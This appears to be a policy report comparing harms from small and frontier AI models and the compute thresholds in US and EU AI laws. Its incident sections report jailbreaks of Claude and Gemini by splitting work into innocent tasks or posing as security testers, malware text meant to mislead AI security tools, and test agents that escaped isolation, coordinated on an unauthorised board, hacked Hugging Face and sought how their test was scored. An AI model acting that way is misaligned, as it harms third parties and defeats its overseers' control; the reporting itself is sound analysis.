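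PromptLock was a research prototype. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* reports that a doctoral candidate, Md Raz, and his colleagues built it to show that a language model could carry out a whole ransomware attack. During testing, they uploaded it to VirusTotal, a site that checks files for malware, where ESET found it without knowing its origin, according to Infosecurity Magazine. ESET learned of the mistake two days after its announcement and published a correction, which The Hacker News (2025) added to its article. PromptLock has no known victims and belongs with the laboratory results.

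On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found a phishing campaign against government bodies. The emails carried an archive, disguised as a ministry document, that contained a program called LAMEHUG. LAMEHUG sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran the Windows commands the model returned. The commands collected information about the computer and copied office documents, which the program then sent to the attackers.

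The model's identity is not in doubt, because its name was in the program, but the attackers' identity is less certain. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that the Ukrainian team linked the campaign to APT28, a Russian military hacking group, with "moderate" confidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, also attributes the campaign to APT28, without that qualification.

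The Qwen model has 32 billion parameters, just over the limit for a small model. The attackers used it through Hugging Face's hosted service, probably with stolen access keys, rather than running it themselves, so the provider could have cut them off. The model added little to their abilities, since a programmer could have written the same commands in advance. Its main benefit may have been that newly generated commands are harder for security software to recognise.

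In November 2025, Google listed five malicious programs with some AI component. It classed two of them, PromptLock and PROMPTFLUX, as experimental. PROMPTFLUX sent requests to Google's hosted Gemini model to rewrite PROMPTFLUX's code, but it could not yet break into a victim's device or network. Google had seen the other three, LAMEHUG, QUIETVAULT and FRUITSHELL, in real operations. QUIETVAULT uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for secrets, and FRUITSHELL contains text meant to mislead AI-based security software. Of the five, only LAMEHUG connects a real attack to a named open-weight model close to the small range.

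Even that case was a sign that attackers were experimenting more than changing how they work. Incident responders told Axios that most attackers still relied overwhelmingly on familiar methods such as phishing and stolen passwords (*AI-powered malware is here*, 2025).

### A risk score in the Dutch benefits office

Much simpler systems can contribute to severe harm when a government relies on them. Over several years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. It ordered many of them to repay large sums, which drove families into debt. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

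The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications for risk. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model learned from earlier cases, and the applications with the highest scores went to an official for review. The official was not told why the score was high. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

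Officials used the model to choose whom to check, but they decided who had committed fraud and how much each family had to repay. They read the law strictly, so a family could lose a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Other families came under suspicion because investigators targeted all the customers of a childcare agency. The total number of victims is therefore not the number harmed by the model, and nobody can say how many would have avoided harm if officials had picked applications at random.

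A scoring model of this kind is far smaller than any modern language model, so no practical compute threshold would have covered it. The harm came from a discriminatory factor, an unexplained score and an office with the power to ruin people's finances, and a rule for high-risk uses could address all three.

### Two intrusions with frontier systems

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage. The attackers chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. They got Claude to help by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to be a security firm testing its clients' defences.

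Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. It explored networks, wrote code to exploit flaws, collected passwords and sorted stolen data, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work. This account comes mainly from Anthropic, which had the logs but did not publish enough technical detail for outsiders to check it.

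AI agents, rather than a human attacker, carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of these agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, when they broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems. An independent investigation published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them, or 58 percent, joined the attack. METR concluded that these agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

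The 700 agents were the attackers, which shows that a failure in a single test can involve hundreds of agents at once. Many agents can be copies of one model, so the number does not mean that 700 different systems independently turned out to be dangerous. The agents targeted one company, though a great many developers depend on its servers.

LAMEHUG's developers planned the theft and used a model to fill in a few commands, while in the two frontier cases the systems themselves worked through many steps of a break-in and adapted to what they found.

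### The cases compared

The table leaves out PromptLock because it harmed nobody.

| Case | Model and size | Kind of harm | Number affected | Strength of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNude and copies, since 2019 | pix2pix variant; well under 1 billion parameters | Fake nude images, extortion | Unknown | Strong for the original app's model; weak for later harm |
| AI-made child abuse images, first half of 2026 | Often customised open image models; sizes mostly unknown | Sexual abuse imagery | 6,310 images; number of children unknown | Strong that AI made them; moderate that most models were open |
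| Voice-cloning fraud, 2023 survey | Unknown | Theft by impersonation | 25% of adults surveyed were victims or knew one | Weak |
| LAMEHUG, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder; 32 billion | Theft of government documents | Not published | Strong for the model; moderate for APT28 |
| Dutch childcare benefits, to 2019 | Risk-scoring model; tiny | False accusations, debt | Tens of thousands of families, not all because of the model | Strong that officials used it; weak for its share of the harm |
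| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Frontier; size undisclosed | Break-ins, data theft | About 30 targets, few breached | Strong for the model; the attackers' identity rests on Anthropic |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI agents; size undisclosed | Unauthorised break-in | One company | Strong: OpenAI identified its agents and METR investigated |

The numbers in the fourth column count different things, so readers can't use them to rank the cases by damage. The table also doesn't give rates. To compare how dangerous small and frontier models are per use, researchers would need to know how often people use each kind, and nobody knows that for downloaded models.

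### What investigators cannot see

A company that hosts a model can read its users' requests. The Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a group linked to China that got help from Gemini by pretending to take part in a hacking contest. An Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, and these details helped Google disrupt the group's operations. If the Iranian group had run an open-weight model on its own computer, Google would not have seen the request.

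The effect on incident counts can be large:

recorded cases = actual cases × chance of discovery

Nobody knows the true chances of discovering misuse, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose criminals misuse hosted models 1,000 times and downloaded models 5,000 times. If investigators discover 20 percent of the hosted misuse and 1 percent of the downloaded misuse, they will record 200 cases with hosted models and 50 with downloaded ones. Hosted misuse will look four times as common as downloaded misuse, although it is actually a fifth as common.

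Access to the logs doesn't guarantee that a company notices in time. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI didn't work out until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible.

Companies also choose what to publish. The public knows about the espionage with Claude because Anthropic decided to report it. Anthropic also chose to disclose that a criminal had used Claude to develop several kinds of ransomware, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Such a report can embarrass a developer, but it can also advertise how carefully it watches its users. Alibaba cannot publish anything similar about people who run Qwen on their own machines, because it has no logs of what they do.

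Investigators may discover an attack without being able to identify the model used in it. They could identify the one used in LAMEHUG because the program had to contact it during the attack. If a criminal uses a model beforehand to write ordinary malicious code, the code may not show which model wrote it. *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first case in which Google believed someone had used AI to develop attack code for a previously unknown software flaw, but it does not name the model.

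Records of abuse images have a different bias. The Internet Watch Foundation finds the images directly, whatever produced them, so it does not depend on a developer's logs. But it cannot see files that offenders keep offline or share through encrypted networks, and it expects that many more customised models exist than its analysts can find. Most of what it misses probably comes from open models, because people can run those in private.

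### Small harms, large harms and model size

Small models already do widespread harm, and some of it is serious. Lightweight image models have been producing fake nudes since 2019, and offenders openly prefer models they can run themselves. A fake sexual image can do lasting damage to a child, and the Dutch families lost far more than most victims of a data theft. The cases therefore only partly support the common summary that small models cause many minor harms while frontier models cause the serious ones. The harms from small models are smaller only in that each incident affects few people and does not threaten a country's infrastructure.

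Grok is an exception in the other direction, since it is a leading developer's hosted product and also produced sexual images on a wide scale. LAMEHUG is a partial exception. It used a model of modest size in what was probably state espionage, but its human authors had planned every step.

The other half of the summary is better supported. Both cases in which AI carried out much of a long intrusion itself involved frontier systems. Two cases are very few, and a similar intrusion with a downloaded model might never become public. However, the pattern is consistent with AISI's simulated network attacks, in which GLM-5.2 got stuck partway.

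This may not last. GLM-5.2 still got about as far as a closed model from November 2025, and the attackers who used Claude were already active in September 2025. So by June 2026, anyone with enough hardware could download a model that was probably about as good at this kind of work as the one Anthropic caught them using. A group with a state's resources could run it on its own servers, where no developer would see the requests.

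## Where laws and bills draw the line

On 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Newsom signed another bill on frontier AI, SB 53. His veto message had questioned rules that depend on cost and computation, yet the new law also sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. New York and Illinois have adopted the same threshold, and the leading bill in Congress uses it too. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. A developer would have to train a model with 30 billion parameters on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold, so small models normally fall below all of these thresholds.

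### A number from 2023

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. The order was meant for models with "at least tens of billions of parameters", among other criteria, according to the definition quoted in LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. Companies had to report to the government on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

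The biological threshold was low enough to cover small models. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 FLOP. The order thus reflected the view that a narrow field might need a much lower threshold, but none of the later American texts below has one.

In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass the 10^26 threshold, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. She sees no strong technical basis for the number, but it spread anyway. Illinois passed SB 315 shortly before two members of Congress released a first draft of their federal proposal (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). A Republican bill in Utah used the same threshold but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

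The table gives the position at the start of December 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | Training compute | Other conditions | Smaller and distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | Revoked January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Definition mentioned tens of billions of parameters | Lower threshold for biology only |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 FLOP | Developer can argue that its model is less capable | Commission can designate models below the threshold |
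| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 FLOP | Strictest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Voluntary incident reports only |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Strictest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Distillation clause removed March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | Definition matches California's | No distillation clause in that definition |
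| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill; one sponsor is rewriting it | 10^26 FLOP | Higher tiers depend on revenue and AI spending | No distillation clause in the definitions as introduced |

### What California decided about smaller models

In the findings that open SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's Legislature explains that it wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also accepts that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that more legislation may be necessary then.

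The Legislature therefore gave frontier models priority without claiming that other models would stay safe. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only a single incident that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No recorded case involving a small model comes close to that threshold, which makes the priority easier to defend. But the definition also requires the incident to involve a frontier model, so it would exclude a disaster of that size caused by a small model.

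SB 53 requires every developer of a model above the threshold to publish a short report when it releases a new one, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and they must not make misleading claims about catastrophic risk. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of such risks from using their models internally.

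The law encourages developers of models below the threshold to report safety incidents but does not require it. This makes it harder to know when the future described in the findings has arrived. If a small model contributed to a serious attack, its developer could choose not to report it, and legislators would lack evidence that might persuade them to extend the law.

The definition also leaves a gap for modified models. The compute count includes later fine-tuning, but a "frontier developer" is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A start-up that downloads a very large model and cheaply removes its refusals therefore seems to have no duties. The definition also does not add a teacher model's training compute to that of a student trained on its outputs.

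SB 53 lacks SB 1047's $100 million cost condition, so it will reach smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. Those companies will have only the law's lighter duties until their revenue passes $500 million.

From 1 January 2027 at the latest, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions. Under the text on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must keep "frontier model" applying to models at the frontier and prefer definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. As training runs grow, these criteria will probably favour a higher threshold. The law does not require the department to find out whether models behind the frontier have become dangerous, and only the Legislature can change the law.

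After the veto, Newsom commissioned the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts published in June 2025. They considered training compute a useful starting point but advised lawmakers to combine it with other measures. SB 53 adds company revenue as a second measure, but revenue reflects how much a company can afford to spend on compliance, not how dangerous its model is. The experts also recommended third-party audits, but neither California nor New York required them in its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

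### New York's clause on distilled models

New York came closest to covering cheap models distilled from expensive ones. An early New York State Senate text of its RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a covered frontier model, whatever the distillation cost. By the time the governor signed the act on 19 December 2025, the clause applied only if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). On 27 March 2026, she signed amendments that removed the clause (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

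The clause would have covered few small models even if it had survived. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 operations, $5 million pays for about 7 × 10^24. Training the 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $1.9 million, well below the clause's $5 million minimum. The original act also applied only to developers that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. It would have covered some cheaper versions of a large laboratory's models, but probably not a start-up's first distilled model.

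The cost of a distilled model also depends on what one counts. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, give the example of a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on about a million worked answers from its own larger model. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, but that the figure would be closer to $1 billion if it included all the research by Meta and DeepSeek behind the model. A rule that counted only the final training run would miss almost every distilled model, while one that also counted the earlier research could cover a start-up because of money other companies had spent.

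Removing the clause brought New York into line with California, but it is not evidence that distilled models are safe. Maldonado points out that developers can also shrink a model by compressing its parameters or deleting some of them, and that the smaller model keeps much of the original's behaviour. Two equally capable models can then fall under different rules because their developers built them in different ways. A law meant to cover these smaller models would have to require tests of what they can do.

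*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends, as Heim and Koessler do, using training compute as a first filter and then letting a model's abilities largely determine which precautions it needs. Direct estimates of risk would be best in principle, the paper argues, but they are too unreliable to decide the matter. SB 53 follows roughly this sequence for the largest developers, whose plans must describe the levels of ability that could pose a catastrophic risk. The compute filter excludes small models before their abilities are considered, however capable they are.

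### Europe's lower and more flexible threshold

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria that include its parameter count, training data, abilities and number of users.

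This power makes the EU's law the only one in the table under which officials could extend frontier duties to a particular small model without new legislation. A small model could come to the Commission's attention just because thousands of businesses use it. However, the Act defines the relevant abilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a small model could be dangerous and still fall far short of that standard.

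The Commission can also change the threshold. Maldonado notes that the Act directs it to consider improvements in training methods and hardware when doing so, and contrasts this with California, where the yearly review leads only to recommendations. Improvements in methods would support a lower threshold, but most of the pressure on the Commission has been to keep up with the growth of the largest models, which would support a higher one.

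The EU's duties for these models also cover a limited set of dangers, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to its code of practice. Designating a small image model would therefore be a poor way to address the fake nudes people make with it.

### The federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, defines a frontier model much as California does. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It has three tiers of developer, and the upper two depend on both revenue and spending. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

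Developers in all three tiers would have to publish reports on new frontier models. Large ones would also need a risk plan and a yearly audit. Very large ones would have to hire a government-licensed organisation to check continuously whether their precautions are adequate, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the bill gives no such power over smaller models.

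The choice of financial test matters for young companies, which often spend heavily before they have many customers. The developers below are invented.

| Largest training run | Revenue | AI spending over three years | Under SB 53 | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $100 million last year | $2 billion | Lighter duties | Large developer |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $600 million last year | $800 million | Strictest duties | Lowest tier |
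| 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | $100 billion last year | $20 billion | No duties | No duties |

The third company is the richest, but it has no obligations under either text because the financial tests apply only to developers whose models have already passed the compute threshold. Its small model might be more widely used than the other two companies' models combined.

The bill would also make it hard to extend the rules to smaller models later. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. Yet the Under Secretary would have to choose thresholds that cover the models posing catastrophic risk, and to take more efficient training into account. If more efficient training made a dangerous ability possible at 10^25 FLOP, the threshold should logically be lowered, but only Congress could do that.

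States might not be able to fill that gap either. As introduced, the bill would stop them from imposing new obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If courts read this provision broadly, a state could be unable to extend its own frontier law to distilled models.

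On 19 November 2026, Trahan published an outline that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one. A state law covering distilled models might qualify, but the full text of the new version was not yet public at the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The bill's future is uncertain. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees but none had reached the floor. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. According to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by 1 December. Her changes would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems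 that help build their successors. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Too many models above the threshold

Much of the recent criticism of compute thresholds is that they will soon cover too many models. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 FLOP and two had used more than 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how these numbers would grow by the end of 2028:

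| Training compute | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning first projected the total computing power available for AI. Data on past training runs suggested it would grow 6.3 times a year, while another analysis suggested 3.4 times. They gave the second figure three times as much weight and arrived at about 4.1 times a year. They then assumed that 40 percent of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the following two years. They divided that training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 percent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

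The forecast is uncertain, as its ranges show, and its weights are a matter of judgement. It also doesn't predict how many models the EU will regulate. Some of the models it counts will be available only outside Europe, and it is unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose. Companies that modify an existing model may also have duties, but the forecast leaves out their versions. It counts models rather than developers, and a company with ten covered models can use much of the same risk plan for all of them.

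As training runs grow, a fixed compute threshold comes to cover models far from the frontier, even if lawmakers never decide to cover them. Suppose the largest training run took 10^26 FLOP in early 2025 and grows fourfold each year. By early 2028 it would take 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP, or 640 times the European threshold of 10^25. A model just above that threshold would then be minor by the standards of its time, but unless the EU had changed the threshold, European law would still presume that the model posed systemic risk.

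As of 9 April 2026, the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had asked it to (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Tens of models were about to exceed the threshold, and the rules were due to become enforceable that August.

One alternative is a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a law covering only models within a factor of ten of that run would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would suit a regulator with a fixed number of staff. But if the largest run grows fourfold each year, today's largest model would fall outside the range in about 20 months. A relative threshold is therefore useful for watching new dangers appear, but it stops covering older ones as they spread.

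Maldonado proposes that the federal government define frontier models by the abilities relevant to catastrophic risk and update the definition regularly. This definition could cover a capable distilled model and exempt a large but weak one. However, she also wants the category to stay small. If a dangerous ability spread to hundreds of cheap models, the category would have to grow to include them or stay limited to the frontier and leave them out.

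### The case for revenue thresholds

Appenzeller and Perault want lawmakers to draw the line by revenue instead of compute or training cost. They write for a16z, an investment firm that backs technology start-ups and also campaigns for what it calls "Little Tech", so many of the companies it funds would benefit from an exemption based on revenue.

One argument for basing rules on a company's revenue rather than a model's development cost is that it is hard to say whose costs count. Several companies often contribute to a single model. One may do the first stage of training, another the fine-tuning, and a third may combine the result with other models. By one estimate, up to 90 percent of a model's true development cost comes before the final training run, in data preparation, experiments and failed attempts. A company's revenue is easier to establish, and it also indicates whether the company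 can pay for lawyers and auditors.

This is a good argument about who can afford to comply, but it does little to show which models are dangerous. A start-up may have no revenue when it releases a powerful model, and a developer may earn nothing from an open-weight model that millions of people download. A law that tested only revenue would exempt both, but could apply to a harmless small model from a very large company. Appenzeller and Perault think a threshold of $100 billion, the figure in a Texas proposal, would probably separate start-ups from their larger rivals, while one of $5 million, from a Colorado proposal, would include many start-ups.

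California and New York use revenue to decide how strict a frontier developer's duties are. Their $500 million threshold spares young companies the heaviest paperwork, but it does not extend the laws to smaller models.

### Rules that apply at any size

Smaller models still face some regulation. Maldonado describes a separate set of American laws that apply to how people use a system rather than how they build it, such as California's rules and Colorado's law on automated decisions, and amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act.

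These laws can become weaker. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, but on 14 May 2026 its governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would still allow state rules on the companies and people who use AI systems, and state laws that protect children.

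Other rules apply to a type of product. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that 14 states enacted laws in the first half of the year on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, or on similar products. Democrats fully controlled six of these states and Republicans the other eight. Laws on sexual images made without consent have drawn similar support from both parties. A companion chatbot can run on a small model, and many of the generators used to make such images are small, so these laws address some of the best-documented harms more directly than any compute threshold would.

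The EU AI Act has rules of both kinds. It classes certain uses as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's credit, and requires risk management and human oversight for them whatever the size of the model. A 2026 amendment postponed these requirements until December 2027 at the earliest. It also banned AI-made intimate imagery without consent, starting on 2 December 2026. The ban will be easier to enforce against companies that sell "nudify" apps than against people who run open models at home.

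## The claim that rules for large models give a false sense of security

Nearly all small models fall outside the frontier duties in the laws just described. Most supporters of those laws accept this limit for now or hope to correct it later. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he suggested that such a limit could itself do harm, because the public might think the law had brought AI under control.

### Four premises

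The false-sense-of-security argument counts against a law only if four things are true:

- The law leaves a real danger uncovered.
- People notice the law.
- They then believe they are safer than they are.
- That mistake does more harm than the law prevents.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. Someone who thinks each premise is 70 percent likely, given the ones before it, should think there is about a 24 percent chance that all of them are true.

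A law gives people a false sense of security only if it reduces their worry more than it reduces the risk. If it cuts the risk by a fifth and people worry a fifth less, they have judged the change correctly.

A simple inequality expresses the comparison of costs. Let L be the yearly harm from the models a law covers, and S the yearly harm from the models it leaves out. The law prevents a share a of L, while misplaced confidence increases S by a share b. The law does more harm than good if:

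b × S > a × L

Suppose the law prevents 20 percent of the harm from large models. If small models do as much harm as large ones, misplaced confidence would have to increase the harm from small models by more than 20 percent to outweigh that benefit. The threshold falls to 5 percent if small models do four times as much harm as large ones, and rises to 80 percent if they do a quarter as much. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much harm small models already do.

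Also, misplaced confidence does harm only if it makes someone drop a useful precaution. A woman who thinks the state has AI under control might stop checking whether a caller who sounds like her son is her son. She has no comparable precaution against a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid. The argument therefore applies better to fraud than to the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

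### What Newsom supported and what he asserted

*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) supports only part of the first premise. The bill's text confirms that its main duties left out smaller models. The message did not show that those models were dangerous, though later evidence suggests they are when used to make fake sexual images and, to a lesser extent, to find software flaws. But most of the recorded harm from small models did not meet the bill's definition of critical harm, so SB 1047 would not have covered it at any model size.

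He did not support the other three premises. He gave no reason to think that Californians had noticed the bill or would misjudge its scope, and he did not weigh that mistake against the harm the bill might prevent. Yet he wrote elsewhere in the message that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

The public may not have been paying much attention. In a reply to the veto, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, accepted that many voters had not thought much about it. He was conceding a weakness in polls that favoured the bill, but the same fact weakens Newsom's claim, since a law can't reassure people who haven't heard of it. A signed law would have attracted more attention than a bill, though nobody knows how much more.

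Newsom's own record also weakens the argument. He wrote that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks. One of them, SB 926, made it a crime to distribute a realistic fake sexual image of someone when this causes them serious distress. Another, AB 2013, required developers to publish information about their training data. Both apply regardless of the model's size. These laws already covered some of what SB 1047 left out, so SB 1047 would have misled mainly people who thought it was California's entire AI policy.

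### Three conclusions from the same complaint

Journalists disagreed about Newsom's complaint. Fortune (2024) reported that he had called the bill too broad. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) gives the same account in its headline, but its opening sentence reports that he found the bill "insufficiently broad". Both readings have some basis in his veto message. If rules should depend on how people use a system, a rule based on size is too broad because it covers harmless uses of large models, and too narrow because it misses dangerous uses of small ones.

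One possible conclusion from the complaint that a law misses small models is that legislators should widen it. In a reply to the veto that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints, Michael Cohen quoted Newsom's sentence about smaller models and pointed out that California could start with rules for bigger models and extend them later. Ashwinee Panda, also reprinted there, called Newsom's veto message "remarkably prescient", because distillation would bring dangerous abilities to small models. Mowshowitz raised the possibility that campaigners would test Newsom's sincerity by returning with a much stronger bill that covered everyone.

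Another conclusion is that rules on use should replace rules on models, as Timothy B. Lee argues in Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024), which opens with the false-sense-of-security sentence. He imagines a legislator in 1984 who makes chip companies certify that their chips are safe, for fear that criminals will put them in bombs and hidden cameras. The companies couldn't usefully do this, because the same image sensor can go into a phone or a spy camera. Lee thinks AI models are similar. A company has to combine a model with other components to make a product, and regulators can judge the danger only when they know what the product can do, who will buy it and whether a person checks its decisions.

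Lee's proposal would cover small models, but it is not necessarily stricter or looser than SB 1047. He treats how much to regulate as a separate question, and he shares some of the fear that rules on use could become more burdensome. A reader's comment below his article says the main disagreement is over how dangerous AI could become. If it will only ever be as dangerous as computer chips, regulating finished systems is enough, but if it could become as dangerous as nuclear weapons, governments will want to control the components, as they control fissile material. Lee's argument also doesn't depend on the claim about false security, because if harm depends on the finished product, regulating the model is a mistake even when the public fully understands the law.

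The remaining conclusion is that there should be no such rule. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a letter on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, celebrates the veto of SB 1047 and claims that the bill would have hurt innovation "without making anyone safer". If that were true, any reassurance from the bill would have been false. The letter supports work on what it calls AI's real risks, but it doesn't ask for a wider bill to replace SB 1047.

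The argument also appears in disputes that don't involve small models. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by disabling both models for all customers. Krikorian objected in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that Chinese laboratories had released comparable models the same week. He accepted that the order could gain some time but denied that it had improved safety. He still wants oversight of AI, with published standards and independent review.

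These speakers all point to a danger that a rule misses, but they draw different conclusions. Which conclusion is right also depends on whether legislators can extend the rule, whether rules on use would stop people who intend harm, and how much the existing rule achieves.

### Replies to the veto

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, answered the same day. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he summarised the criticism as a claim that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He said he would have welcomed the governor's suggestions while the text could still be changed. He told KQED's *California Blinks* (2024) that Newsom's office had not engaged with his office as the bill went through the Legislature, though Wiener had met some of the bill's strongest opponents and made significant changes in response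 to constructive criticism.

Many of the bill's supporters concluded that Newsom didn't mean what he wrote. thezvi argues that a lower threshold would have made a veto more likely. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in the same post, doubted that anyone in California believed Newsom's explanation, and blamed lobbying. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Sad times for AI safety*, called the explanation disingenuous and wrote that neither side took it seriously. Astral Codex Ten's account of the campaign, based on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, says that opponents had demanded guarantees for small developers and supporters had gladly given them. It argues that hardly anyone had opposed the bill for being too lenient on small models.

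Other evidence supports this suspicion. A few days before the veto, Newsom had said he was worried about the bill's "chilling effect", especially on open-source developers. After the veto, Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, thanked him for helping small entrepreneurs and universities, although he had objected in his veto message that the bill left smaller models alone. A year later he signed SB 53, which, like the vetoed bill, puts its duties on frontier developers.

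But Newsom's position could also be consistent. He may have wanted to spare small developers from safety tests while placing duties on a hospital or power company that uses a small model for important decisions. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, believed Newsom was sincere about at least some of this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed Newsom's agreement that AI needs rules. Thad Kousser, a political scientist, suggested to KQED that officials who couldn't judge the technical claims may have thought a veto was safer.

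Cohen's reply, that California could start with large models and add others later, is more useful than questioning Newsom's motives because it works even if he was sincere. A law that covers half of a danger leaves less of it unregulated than a veto does. Astral Codex Ten similarly writes that Newsom objected that the bill regulated too little, and so ensured that nothing would be regulated. Someone worried about small models should therefore prefer the partial law, unless it makes the rest of the danger worse or makes a better law less likely.

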